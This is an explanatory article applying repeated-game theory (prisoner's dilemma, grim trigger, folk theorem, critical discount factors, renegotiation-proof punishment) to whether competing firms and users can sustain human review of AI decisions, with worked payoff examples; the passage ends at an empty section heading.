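# Can Repeated Competition Sustain Restraint in Delegating to AI?

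## Why repeated competition might restrain delegation to AI

Delegating to AI means handing decisions or work to AI systems with little or no human review. An insurer delegates when it lets a model settle claims that no employee reads, and an army delegates when it lets software pick targets that no officer checks. Review takes time and money, so a competitor that drops it can gain on those that keep it. This can push firms or states to delegate more than any of them would if all could stop together. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, suggests that competitors who expect to face each other repeatedly may hold back, even without a regulator or treaty, because a rival can retaliate later.

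Suppose two firms, A and B, sell claims handling to the same insurers. Every quarter, each firm decides whether people will keep reviewing its AI systems' decisions. Restraint means keeping the review even though the other firm could gain by dropping its own. A breach means delegating more than the level the two firms have been keeping to. The table gives each firm's profit for the quarter in millions of dollars, with A's first.

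| | B restrains | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 2, 16 |
| **A breaches** | 16, 2 | 4, 4 |

The numbers are invented, but the situation is ordinary. A firm that breaches alone saves the reviewers' wages, answers faster and takes customers from its rival. When both breach, neither has an advantage, prices fall towards the new, lower cost, and both firms pay for the errors that reviewers would have caught.

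It is less clear how much a real firm would save by dropping human review. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) leaves open how much efficiency firms lose by keeping people as the final decision-makers. It cites a fact-checking experiment in which AI did better alone than when combined with people. The experiment covers only one task, and average accuracy is weak evidence about the rare, expensive failures that review is meant to catch. But it suggests that firms may be tempted to drop review for better results as well as lower wage costs.

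Now suppose the firms compete for only one quarter. If B restrains, A earns 16 by breaching and 10 by restraining. If B breaches, A earns 4 by breaching and 2 by restraining. A therefore earns more by breaching whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both breach and each earns 4, whereas each would have earned 10 if both had restrained.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. They write T for the temptation to breach alone (16), R for the reward of joint restraint (10), P for the punishment of joint breach (4) and S for the "sucker's payoff" of restraining against a breacher (2). The dilemma requires T > R > P > S. The political scientist Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, adds that R must exceed the average of T and S, so that players earn less by taking turns exploiting each other than by joint restraint. Here taking turns would bring each firm an average of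 9 a quarter, compared with 10 from joint restraint.

Not every AI race has this payoff structure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) sets T at 2.4, P at 2, R at 1 and S at 0.6, so in any single round two reckless players do better than two careful ones. Joint caution can be better only because of the risk of disaster that accumulates over the whole race.

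### What a second quarter changes

If the firms will meet again next quarter, B can respond then to what A does today. By breaching, A gains 6 today (16 instead of 10). If B responds by dropping its own review, A earns 4 next quarter instead of 10, a loss of 6. One quarter of retaliation cancels the gain, and any further quarter leaves A worse off. The threat of retaliation deters a breach only if the firms don't know which quarter will be their last. If they know, nothing deters a breach in that quarter. Both firms will then breach in it regardless, so nothing deters a breach in the quarter before it, and so on back to the first.

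Each quarter is one play of the stage game, and the whole series is a repeated game. A loss next quarter weighs less than an equal gain today. The discount factor, δ, is the present value of a payoff of 1 received one round later. Axelrod gives two reasons why δ is below 1. People value later payoffs less, and there is always some chance that the players will not meet again, because one of them moves away, dies or goes bankrupt. If A's managers value next quarter's dollar at 98 cents and see a 95 percent chance that the contest will continue, δ is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93.

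Suppose B follows the grim trigger strategy, restraining until A's first breach and breaching forever after. A's best choice then depends on δ. If δ is 0.9, a dollar every quarter, starting now, is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 dollars today, so steady restraint is worth 10 × 10 = 100 to A. A breach brings 16 at once and 4 in every later quarter, for a total of 16 + 36 = 52 in today's terms, so A restrains. If δ is 0.2 and the payoffs are the same, restraint is worth 12.5 and a breach 17, so A breaches. The weight of expected later rounds in today's choice is now called the shadow of the future, after Axelrod's description of the future casting a shadow back upon the present.

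Retaliation deters A only if A believes that B would carry it out. Suppose B threatened to sell below cost for five years after any breach. If A breached anyway, B would have to either ruin itself or let the matter go, and A can foresee that B would let it go. An empty threat like this can still be part of an ordinary equilibrium, in which no player gains by departing from its strategy while the others keep to theirs, because nobody ever tests the threat. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player gains by departing after any history of play, including histories in which somebody has already breached. With δ at 0.9, the grim trigger meets this standard. Once both firms expect breach from then on, B earns 4 by breaching and 2 by restraining, so B wants to carry out its threat.

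### The folk theorem

Restraint between A and B is one case of the folk theorem, a general result so named because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. The theorem applies to players who see one another's past moves and whose game has no known last round. If they are patient enough, they can sustain in equilibrium any average payoffs possible in the stage game, provided that each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. For A and B that lowest payoff is 4, since a firm that always breaches never earns less.

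The version that fits the two firms comes from the economist James Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). In it, players return permanently to the single-round equilibrium after the first departure. If players are patient enough, this threat can sustain any outcome that they all prefer to that equilibrium. Friedman was explicitly concerned only with Nash equilibrium, but Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) pointed out in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that his strategies are also subgame-perfect.

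Fudenberg and Maskin extended the full theorem, including credible threats, to players who discount. Earlier proofs had assumed that players do not discount, though firms do. For two players, the result holds once δ is close enough to 1, and the punishments need to last only a fixed number of rounds. With three or more players, they needed an extra condition, which allows the group to reward players who accept losses to punish others. The effect of patience can also be abrupt. In their prisoner's dilemma example, joint breach in every round is the only equilibrium for any δ below 1/2, but at exactly 1/2 many others appear, including joint restraint.

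The theorem shows that restraint is possible among patient competitors, but it gives no reason to think they will arrive at it. Joint breach in every quarter remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium however patient A and B are, because a firm that expects its rival to breach forever does best to breach too. There are countless other equilibria. For example, B could breach every fourth quarter while A tolerated it, which would give A an average of 8 and B 11.5. Both figures are above 4, so sufficiently patient firms could get stuck in this arrangement.

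*The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) describes the theorems as defining a set of equilibrium outcomes. Choosing among those outcomes requires another theory. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) finds that subgame perfection puts virtually no restriction on what an observer might see over a finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. If A and B are patient, the theory is consistent with either three years of unbroken human review or three years of breaches.

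The theory is more useful for ruling out restraint. The grim trigger punishes even the smallest breach as severely as possible. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, reports a proof by Hegselmann and Flache that any form of conditional cooperation requires the conditions under which the grim trigger sustains cooperation. If two firms are too impatient for the grim trigger to sustain restraint, no gentler strategy will sustain it either.

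That does not make the grim trigger a good strategy to use. For his 1984 book, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won against thirteen other entries. It restrains first and then copies the rival's last move. It won again in a second tournament of 62 entries from six countries, although the entrants knew the results of the first. Friedman entered the grim trigger in both and finished 7th and 52nd. Some rival programs occasionally breached to see what they could get away with, and a single breach made the grim trigger retaliate for the rest of the game, which hurt both sides. Axelrod adds that a mistaken belief that the other player has breached does the same damage. Unlike firms, the programs could not announce their threats beforehand, so the tournaments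 may understate what a severe threat achieves when everyone knows about it.

### Cooperation between AI developers

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In their terms, a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safe and socially beneficial development, and defects if it lets that investment fall below that level. Companies that cooperate still compete over everything else. They worried that the usual outside pressures on product safety are weak for AI, because customers cannot easily judge how risky a complex model is and many harms fall on people who never bought it. They also assumed at least a moderate advantage to being first, but conceded that this might be false.

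They name five things that make a company more willing to cooperate: more confidence that the others will, a better outcome from joint cooperation (R), a smaller loss from being exploited (S), a smaller gain from exploiting others (T), and a worse outcome from joint defection (P). The effect of confidence depends on repetition, as the two firms show. Let p be the probability A assigns to B showing restraint. In a single quarter, A expects 10p + 2(1 − p) from restraint and 16p + 4(1 − p) from breach. Breach has the higher expected payoff for every p, so even complete trust in B would not stop A from breaching.

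Trust begins to matter when firms compete over many quarters. Suppose each firm chooses at the outset between the grim trigger and always breaching, with δ at 0.9. If B chooses the grim trigger, A gets 100 by doing the same and 52 by always breaching. If B always breaches, A gets 38 with the grim trigger and 40 by always breaching. A therefore does better with the grim trigger if it thinks B is more than 4 percent likely to choose it too. This threshold is low because a restrained A loses only 2 against a breacher, in the first quarter, before it switches to breaching. Askell and colleagues likewise observe that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does. They analyzed a single round for simplicity and expected this to make their analysis too pessimistic, if anything.

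This argument assumes that A finds out what B did. An early critic of the paper objected that companies may have trouble learning how careful their competitors are, and that a repeated game in which nobody sees past moves is the same as a one-shot game. The critic wanted transparency added as a sixth factor. In the example, A could infer B's move from A's own profit, since a profit of 2 instead of 10 has only one explanation. Real profits change for many reasons at once, so a company may not be able to tell from its profits that a rival has stopped reviewing a tenth of its model's decisions. Askell and colleagues had partly anticipated this problem. They wrote that openness about intentions and actions affects whether other companies cooperate, and that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement.

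### Three reasons for doubt

Even if AI developers could see each other's moves perfectly, their situation may differ from that of two firms that face the same four payoffs every quarter. AI capabilities can change quickly, and a breach that would bring 16 this year might bring several times as much next year, or put the breaching firm so far ahead that retaliation no longer hurts it. Askell and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that very rapid progress might make responsible development more like a one-shot game than a repeated one, which would weaken the incentive to cooperate.

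Firms may also not survive long enough for their rivals' future responses to matter. A start-up that expects to run out of money within a year has little to fear from what its rivals will do after that. Its rivals know this, so they have less reason to hold back themselves.

The contest may also end because one competitor wins so decisively that the others can no longer reward or punish it. If everyone expects this, restraint may unravel before it happens. In 2019 Askell and colleagues considered the idea of a definite finish line speculative and thought that AI development might be a perpetual race to stay ahead, though they also cited work by Breitmoser and colleagues in which perpetual races tend to end with one firm dominant. Much depends on whether competitors know when the contest will end. As Axelrod noted, the backward reasoning requires a last round that both players can identify.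 When neither can identify it, the risk that each round may be the last is represented by a lower δ.

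## Writing down the payoffs of restraint and delegation

To apply the theory to a real market, an analyst has to replace invented payoffs with estimates. The analyst first has to decide who the players are, what counts as a breach, how long a round lasts and what rivals can see. These choices can determine whether restraint looks possible.

The players are those whose choices change one another's payoffs and who could respond to a breach. In claims handling these are the competing firms, but sometimes they include employees within a firm. A firm may require its staff to review every claim while employees with daily targets approve whatever the model proposes. Competition among employees is then part of what erodes review, and an understanding between the firms' managers would not prevent it.

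A breach has to be defined by a quantity that someone could measure. This could be the share of decisions that take effect without human review or the share of tasks that AI performs. The two can differ widely. If AI drafts every decision and an employee checks each draft, the firm has automated most of the work without leaving any decision unreviewed. The definition of review matters too, since an employee who approves a claim every five seconds catches few errors. A usable rule for the two firms might be that an adjuster reads the file of every claim above $5,000.

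The simplest choice for the length of a round is the time a rival needs to notice a breach and respond. Suppose a firm loses customers at the annual renewal and only then learns that its rival has dropped review. The round is a year in this case, and all four payoffs have to cover a year, even if both firms count profits quarterly.

How soon a rival notices that a firm has delegated work to AI depends on how the firm does it. Mass layoffs are hard to hide. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees, and its chief executive said publicly that AI had made many of their roles unnecessary. Rivals can see much less when a firm keeps its reviewers but tells them to check one claim in ten.

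The payoffs are easier to estimate in parts. In the claims-handling example, joint restraint earns each firm 10 a quarter. Suppose dropping review saves 3 in wages and costs 2 in errors. A firm that does it alone also gains 5 from the customers it takes, so T = 10 + 3 − 2 + 5 = 16. Losing those customers costs its rival 8, so S = 10 − 8 = 2. If both drop review, neither takes customers from the other, but competition lowers prices, which costs each firm 7, so P = 10 + 3 − 2 − 7 = 4. The dilemma depends on that fall in prices, because if it cost each firm less than 1, both would earn more without review than with it.

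An analyst can take R from the firms' accounts, because it is the payoff they receive now. The other payoffs describe events that may never have happened, so estimates of them will be rough. Even so, an analyst who knows only how the four payoffs rank can often rule out a prisoner's dilemma. The sizes of the payoffs are needed to check whether R exceeds the average of T and S, and to work out how patient the firms must be to sustain restraint.

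### Firms that automate away their customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, derive all four payoffs from a few economic quantities. In their model, N identical firms each have L tasks, with one worker per task. A firm can keep a worker at wage w or use AI at cost c, which saves s = w − c per task. Workers who lose their jobs then spend less on what the firms sell. If workers spend a share λ of their income on the sector's products, and new jobs or transfers replace a share η of their lost wages, each automated task destroys demand of

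ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

The firms all sell at the same market price, so they share this loss equally. The firm that automates the task keeps the whole saving s but bears only ℓ/N of the lost demand, and its rivals bear the rest.

In the frictionless version of the model, the last task is as easy to automate as the first, so a firm automates either everything or nothing. Let Π₀ be each firm's profit when nobody automates. A firm that automates alone saves sL and loses ℓL/N in revenue. A firm that holds back while the other N − 1 automate saves nothing and loses (N − 1)ℓL/N in revenue. The table adds an invented example with ten firms, 1,000 tasks per firm, a wage of $50,000 and an AI cost of $30,000. Workers spend 80 percent of their income on the sector's products and recover a quarter of their lost wages, so s is $20,000 and ℓ is $30,000. Π₀ is $40 million.

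| Payoff | Formula | Example ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| T, automating alone | Π₀ + L(s − ℓ/N) | 57 |
| R, nobody automates | Π₀ | 40 |
| P, everybody automates | Π₀ + L(s − ℓ) | 30 |
| S, holding back alone | Π₀ − Lℓ(1 − 1/N) | 13 |

Subtracting the rows gives T − R = P − S = L(s − ℓ/N). Automating therefore adds the same amount, here $17 million, whatever the other firms do. Full automation is the best choice for every firm whenever s > ℓ/N. It harms them jointly whenever s < ℓ, because P is then below R. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when both conditions hold:

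ℓ/N < s < ℓ.

More competitors widen this range because each bears a smaller share of the damage it causes. A monopolist bears all of the damage, so it has no reason to automate too much.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that voluntary restraint fails and that only a tax on automation, set at ℓ(1 − 1/N) per task, fully corrects the problem. This is mainly because automating is the best choice whatever rivals do, so a non-binding promise changes nobody's incentives. That argument is enough for the one-round game they analyze, but not for the repeated game, where a grim trigger would sustain restraint in the example for any δ of at least 17/27, or about 0.63.

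Their other reasons do bear on repeated competition, though they argue them in words, without a model. They doubt that rivals can observe or verify a firm's automation rate, because it is internal to the firm. They also expect breaches to be harder to detect and punishment harder to sustain when there are many firms, and they think each firm contributes too little to the damage to motivate a negotiation. In the example, each firm causes $30 million of damage a year, and each rival bears $3 million of it. A rival that saw the loss might attribute it to an ordinary bad year.

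They add that automation involves large sunk costs and is hard to reverse, so punishment cannot undo a breach. But punishment deters by making a breach unprofitable, and the rivals' retaliation would do that here by cutting the breaching firm's payoff from 57 to 30. Irreversibility does rule out forgiveness. Once the rivals have replaced their own staff in retaliation, a strategy such as tit-for-tat cannot bring everyone back to restraint, so one mistaken accusation could end restraint permanently.

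Firms can gain from restraint even if some rivals automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that a coalition takes account only of the damage its members do to one another, so only a coalition of all firms reaches the joint optimum. But in the example, if seven of the ten firms hold back, each of the seven earns $31 million, slightly more than the $30 million it would earn if all ten automated. If only six held back, each would earn $28 million, so they would do better to automate too. The seven would have to tolerate three outsiders earning $51 million each, and any member could raise its own profit to $48 million by leaving.

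The mechanism also has limited reach. Firms that handle insurance claims could not ruin themselves this way, because their employees do not buy claims handling, so λ and ℓ are both close to zero. The model fits a whole economy, or a large part of one, better than a single industry, and an economy contains far more than ten firms.

### Users who stop checking

In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) studies the people who use AI systems rather than the firms that employ them, and distinguishes five strategies, ordered from the most human effort to the least. In reflective augmentation, users argue with an AI output and adopt a conclusion only after reconstructing the reasons for it. In collaborative synthesis, they set the goals and refine the output with the system over several turns. In supervisory verification, they audit each output before using it. In selective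 offloading, they delegate low-stakes tasks and check high-stakes ones. In instrumental delegation, they accept outputs unless an error is obvious.

People move between these strategies as their trust changes, as they notice errors, and as checking feels more or less burdensome. Users who care mainly about how much they produce tend to settle into instrumental delegation. They check little, so they are slow to discover the errors that would reduce their trust.

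Hila treats the choice between responsible use and delegation as a prisoner's dilemma. Responsible users verify when the stakes require it, and delegative users maximize output. The paper assumes the payoff order T > R > P > S without assigning numbers. Hila also describes a separate coordination game for small groups such as start-ups, in which members decide whether to disclose their use of AI and document their sources. Each member does best by matching the others, and everyone is better off matching on high standards than on low ones.

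Hila expects a whole population to reach one of three equilibria. Without communication or rules, careful users may end up delegating because they cannot keep pace with a majority that already does, which Hila calls delegation lock-in. If people discuss acceptable use with their peers, a minority may keep checking, a mixed equilibrium called stratified assurance. If institutions impose effective audits, disclosure rules and penalties, the result is what Hila calls high-integrity provenance.

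Lock-in here means that leaving a shared way of working costs so much that people stay in it while its results get worse. Hila adapts a formula from the economist Brian Arthur, who studied how inferior technologies become entrenched. The value of delegating when n people delegate is

U(n) = Q(n)/C + r·n,

where Q is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take and r is the benefit from each other person who works the same way. Delegation keeps C low. Past some level of adoption Q falls, because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to judge what they receive. The term r·n keeps growing, however, and can hold people in place.

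Hila describes the result of mass adoption as a prisoner's dilemma, but the formula allows other games too. Suppose quality per unit of effort is always 35 for those who check, but 45 for someone who delegates alone and 30 once everyone delegates. Let m be the extra benefit each person gets when everyone checks or everyone delegates. The order of the payoffs then depends on m.

| m | T | R | P | S | Game |
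|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 37 | 32 | 35 | Chicken |
| 8 | 45 | 43 | 38 | 35 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 | 45 | 55 | 50 | 35 | Stag hunt |

With these numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if m is between 5 and 10. Below 5 it is chicken, in which each player prefers to do the opposite of what the other does. A threat to respond to delegation by delegating permanently is then hard to believe, because retaliating earns 32, less than the 35 from continuing to check.

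Above 10, nobody gains by being the first to stop checking, so restraint holds without any threat. Joint delegation is just as stable. The payoff of someone who went back to checking alone would fall from 50 to 35, and they would gain only if the others went back at the same time. This is the clearest case of lock-in, and patience would not end it. People would need a common date for switching or a rule that made them switch together, which is roughly what Hila wants institutions to provide.

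### When there is nothing to restrain

Before asking how patient competitors are, an analyst should check each condition of the prisoner's dilemma: T > R, R > P, P > S, and R > (T + S)/2. In the layoff model, T + S always equals R + P, so the last condition holds whenever R > P.

If T is below R, restraint needs no enforcement. In the layoff model this happens when a firm's own share of the lost demand exceeds what it saves by automating, which requires very few competitors. With the numbers from the ten-firm example, even two firms would automate, and only a monopolist would hold back.

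If P is above R, the competitors do better when they all delegate, and repeated play gives them no reason to hold back. This case may be common. When AI costs $15,000 per task instead of $30,000, s rises to $35,000 and joint automation raises each firm's profit from $40 million to $45 million. In the frictionless model, cheaper AI therefore removes the firms' dilemma, although their workers still lose income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate their results with an AI cost of 30 percent of the wage, λ of 0.5 and η of 0.3. With those values s is twice ℓ, so without frictions all firms would gain from full automation.

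They still find too much automation with those values, because their general model makes each further task harder to automate. One illustration has seven firms, with the cost of integration set so that each firm's best choice is to automate 65 percent of its tasks, while 35 percent would be best for all of them together. Compared with no automation, each firm's profit rises by 6.1 percent of the original wage bill if all seven automate 35 percent of tasks, and by 1.6 percent if all seven automate 65 percent. A firm that automates 65 percent while the others stay at 35 gains 10.6 percent, and a firm that stays at 35 percent while the others automate 65 loses 2.9 percent, so the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. But if the analyst defines restraint as no automation at all, R is 0 and P is 1.6, so the firms would rather all automate. The same market can pass or fail the test depending on how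 much automation the analyst counts as restraint, so it is worth trying several levels.

Public policy can also change the order of R and P. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model a similar loss of demand, in which automation moves income from workers to owners who spend less of it. If policy does not respond, the loss can cause a slump in which every firm's sales and profits fall. If the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, the same automation produces a boom. They warn that full employment may be hard to maintain, because early automation raises inflation, and interest rates may later fall to zero. The layoff model has no central bank, so an analyst who relies on it alone may find a dilemma that monetary policy would remove. Retraining could have a similar effect, since η is 1 and ℓ is zero if displaced workers recover their full wages, but Hemenway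 Falk and Tsoukalas point out that workers in past episodes suffered large and lasting losses.

Competitors may also disagree about whether they are in a dilemma. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) studies owners who hand output decisions to managers and pay them to produce more. When all firms choose their output at the same time, delegation hurts every firm. When they choose in sequence, firms that commit late earn more than they would without delegation, and firms that commit early earn less. The late firms would therefore have no reason to agree to stop delegating. The paper models human managers and assumes linear costs and demand, but the same split could arise between AI leaders and followers.

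Sometimes only measurement can settle the order of the payoffs. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeated market experiment in which participants acted as firms competing on price. One group set its own prices, another could delegate pricing to a self-learning algorithm that tended to collude, and a third could take the algorithm's recommendations and override them. Prices were lower in both groups with the algorithm than in the group without it, although such an algorithm might be expected to raise prices and make joint delegation attractive to sellers. Lower prices are bad for sellers and good for buyers, so restraint among these sellers would have come at their customers' expense.

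### Using models of development speed

Most models of AI races describe how fast competitors develop AI but don't directly represent how much they delegate to it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the two as separate research directions, one about how developers, users and regulators interact and the other about how people and machines divide responsibility.

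In a race model, speed can stand for the degree of delegation when waiting for human review slows a competitor down. If a developer needs ten days for each round of improvements to a model, and work stops for four of them while people check code and test results, dropping the checks cuts the round to six days and makes the developer about 1.7 times as fast. An analyst can then read "fast" as "without review" and use 1.7 as the advantage of a breach. If the next round can begin while people are still checking the last one, dropping review saves wages but hardly any time, and the race model would greatly overstate the temptation to breach.

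Substituting speed for delegation also fails when competitors have other ways to go faster. A developer that doubles its computing power may speed up without giving any decisions to AI, and a rival that treated this as a breach would be punishing restraint. The model's payoffs must also match those of delegation. A race model usually rewards whoever is ahead, but an insurer that lets software settle claims saves money every quarter, even if it never overtakes a competitor.

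## Calculating the patience and detection speed that restraint requires

Restraint pays once competitors are patient enough, and the payoffs determine how patient that is. Suppose two firms both follow the grim trigger, so that one breach ends restraint for good. A firm that always restrains earns R every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today. A firm that breaches earns T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as breaching when

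R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ δ* = (T − R)/(T − P).

Game theorists call δ* the critical discount factor. The two claims-handling firms' quarterly payoffs are T = 16, R = 10, P = 4 and S = 2, so their δ* is 6/12, or 0.5. S does not appear in the formula because a firm deciding whether to be the first to breach compares only the other three payoffs.

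An equivalent condition is δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (T − R)/(R − P). The left side is the total weight of all later rounds when the present round has a weight of 1. The right side is the one-time gain from a breach divided by the loss in each later round. Here a breach gains 6 once and then loses 6 every quarter, so the later quarters together must count for at least as much as the present one, which requires δ ≥ 0.5.

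An analyst with only rough estimates of T and P should try a range of values. If T, the payoff from breaching alone, is 13 instead of 16, δ* falls to 0.33. If T is 22, δ* rises to 0.67. It also rises to 0.67 if T stays at 16 but prices fall less after a joint breach, leaving P at 7, because halving the loss from retaliation has the same effect on δ* as doubling the gain from a breach.

### Punishment that lasts one round

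Tit-for-tat punishes a breach for one round and then follows whatever the rival does. If A breaches in every round against tit-for-tat, B copies it from the second round on, so A earns the same as it would against the grim trigger and restraint again requires a δ of at least 0.5. But A can also breach in every other round. B restrains while A breaches, and B breaches in the next round while A restrains. A therefore earns T, S, T, S and so on, which is worth (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Steady restraint is worth R/(1 − δ), or R(1 + δ)/(1 − δ²). It is at least as good as alternating when R + δR ≥ T + δS, which gives

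δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

For the two firms this is 6/8, or 0.75. If δ is 0.6, steady restraint is worth 25 to A, steady breach 22 and alternating 26.9, so A alternates. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) derives the same two conditions for a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the grim trigger needs a δ of at least 1/2 and tit-for-tat at least 2/3.

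An analyst should use the larger of the two numbers, because the alternating condition is stricter only when T + S exceeds R + P. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which T is 5, R is 3, P is 0 and S is −5. The payoff for restraining against a breacher is so low there that nobody would want to alternate. The alternating condition is only 0.25, so the analyst should use the grim-trigger condition of 0.4.

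Tit-for-tat also has a credibility problem. Suppose δ is 0.9 and A breaches once. If B retaliates and both firms then keep copying each other, they alternate breaches forever, which is worth 93.7 to B. If B overlooks the breach, both return to restraint, which is worth 100. B would therefore rather overlook the breach, and A can predict this. The tit-for-tat condition is therefore most useful for competitors who match one another out of habit or company policy, without recalculating after each breach.

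### Doubt about what the rival will do

A firm may breach even when δ is above the grim-trigger threshold, because it does not know whether its rival will restrain. Kang notes that research on repeated games finds that a cooperative equilibrium is necessary for high cooperation but not sufficient. The risk-dominance threshold partly accounts for this uncertainty. One of two strategies is risk-dominant if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to use either.

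Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to follow the grim trigger and to breach always. A considers the same two strategies. If A follows the grim trigger, it earns R/(1 − δ) against a grim-trigger rival and S + δP/(1 − δ) against a breacher. If A always breaches, it earns T + δP/(1 − δ) against a grim-trigger rival and P/(1 − δ) against a breacher. Adding the two payoffs for each strategy and comparing the sums, A prefers the grim trigger when

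δ ≥ (T + P − S − R)/(T − S).

For the two firms, this threshold is δ = 8/14, or about 0.57. Above it, A restrains even if it thinks B is slightly more likely to breach than to restrain. The confidence A needs falls quickly as δ rises. A has to be 60 percent sure that B will restrain when δ is 0.55, 40 percent sure at 0.6, and only 14 percent sure at 0.75.

The gap between this threshold and the grim-trigger threshold depends on how much a firm loses when it restrains while its rival breaches. In Kang's game, where S is −5, the grim trigger needs a δ of 0.4 but risk dominance needs 0.7. Similarly, a small company that could lose its only large customer to a rival that drops review may refuse to restrain first, even though restraint would be stable once both firms trusted each other.

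| Question about the competitors | Condition on δ | Two firms |
|---|---|---|
| Can permanent retaliation sustain restraint? | at least (T − R)/(T − P) | 0.50 |
| Would a firm restrain if it gave its rival even odds of restraining? | at least (T + P − S − R)/(T − S) | 0.57 |
| Can copying the rival's last move sustain restraint? | at least the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S) | 0.75 |

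If δ is 0.45, the two firms cannot sustain restraint. At 0.52, they can in principle, but only if each is nearly certain that the other will show restraint. At 0.8, they can sustain it even if they simply copy each other.

### Harsher punishment

The grim trigger punishes a breach by returning the firms to joint breach, but some firms can punish each other more severely. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) reproduces the economist Dilip Abreu's argument that the limits of collusion depend on how severe a punishment firms can credibly threaten. The lower the payoff after a breach, the less patient a firm needs to be to find the breach unprofitable.

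Severe threats are often empty, as with the earlier firm that threatened to sell below cost for five years. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, addresses this by treating punishment as a planned path of play. A strategy specifies what the players do at first and after any departure, including a departure from a punishment already under way. A player that refuses to take part in a punishment can then be punished next.

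Suppose the two firms agree that any breach leads to one quarter of selling below cost, in which each firm loses 6, followed by a return to restraint. If either firm stays out of the price war, earning 0 that quarter, the war takes place in the following quarter instead. A breach gains a firm 6 at once and costs it 16 a quarter later, when it earns −6 instead of 10. Breaching does not pay if 16δ is at least 6, so δ must be at least 0.375. Staying out of the war also gains 6 at once and costs 16 a quarter later, so the condition is the same. A firm with a δ of 0.4 would therefore join the price war despite the loss, because joining is the quickest way back to earning 10 a quarter. The same firm would breach under the grim trigger, which requires a δ of at least 0.5.

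One of Kang's games has the same structure. Two brands take turns offering promotions. The brand that promotes earns 4 and the other earns −1. If both promote, each earns 0. After any departure from this pattern, the brands fight a price war for two rounds, earning −2 each per round, and then go back to taking turns. Kang calculates that this arrangement needs a δ of only about 0.16. If the brands punished departures by both promoting in every later round, they would need a δ of 0.25.

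This method cannot help when a joint breach is already the worst punishment firms can threaten. In the original two-firm example, the grim trigger already holds a breaching firm to a payoff of 4, the least its rival can force on it, so the lowest possible threshold is 0.5. The method also cannot help in the frictionless layoff model, where the worst rivals can do to a firm is automate everything.

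### Punishment that firms would rather call off

Under the grim trigger, both firms earn 4 a quarter forever after a breach, although they could earn 10 by starting again. Their managers therefore have an incentive to agree to forget the breach. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes this as a long-standing challenge for the theory, because punishments that leave everyone worse off lose credibility when players are free to renegotiate.

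Deterrence is weaker the sooner the firms are expected to restore restraint after a breach. If A expects talks to restore it after one quarter of joint breach, A gains 6 now and loses 6 a quarter later, so breaching is worthwhile at any δ below 1. If the joint breach would last two quarters, restraint requires δ + δ² to be at least 1, which means a δ of at least about 0.62. If it would last three quarters, a δ of about 0.54 is enough.

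*Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the others could hold it to, even if they can renegotiate. The punishments benefit the punisher, who therefore has no wish to call them off. This result disproved the economist Joseph Farrell's 1983 conjecture that players who could renegotiate could sustain nothing better than joint breach.

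For the two firms, such a punishment could work as follows. If A breaches, A must restore human review for the next two quarters while B drops its own, and then both restrain again. A earns 16 in the quarter of the breach, 2 in each of the next two quarters, and 10 a quarter after that. At a δ of 0.5 this is worth 20, the same as steady restraint, so above 0.5 A does better not to breach. A must also be willing to accept the punishment. If it refuses, it earns 4 in that quarter and the two quarters of punishment start over, which above 0.5 is worse for A than accepting. B earns 16 in each of those two quarters, compared with 10 under restraint, so B would turn down an offer to skip them. The threshold is 0.5, the same as for the grim trigger, but restraint returns after half a year.

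Kang's benchmark for the prisoner's dilemma is similar, with three rounds of punishment during which the player that breached does not retaliate. Rules like these require both sides to agree on who breached first. They also require A to be able to restore its review, so they are better suited to delegation that a firm can reverse by changing a setting than to delegation that came with mass layoffs.

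Farrell and Eric Maskin worked out general conditions for renegotiation-proof outcomes in a 1989 paper, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) gives a counterexample to one step of a proof in that paper and a correct proof with slightly stricter conditions. The two-firm case does not depend on that proof, because the payoffs above can be checked one by one.

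### More than two competitors

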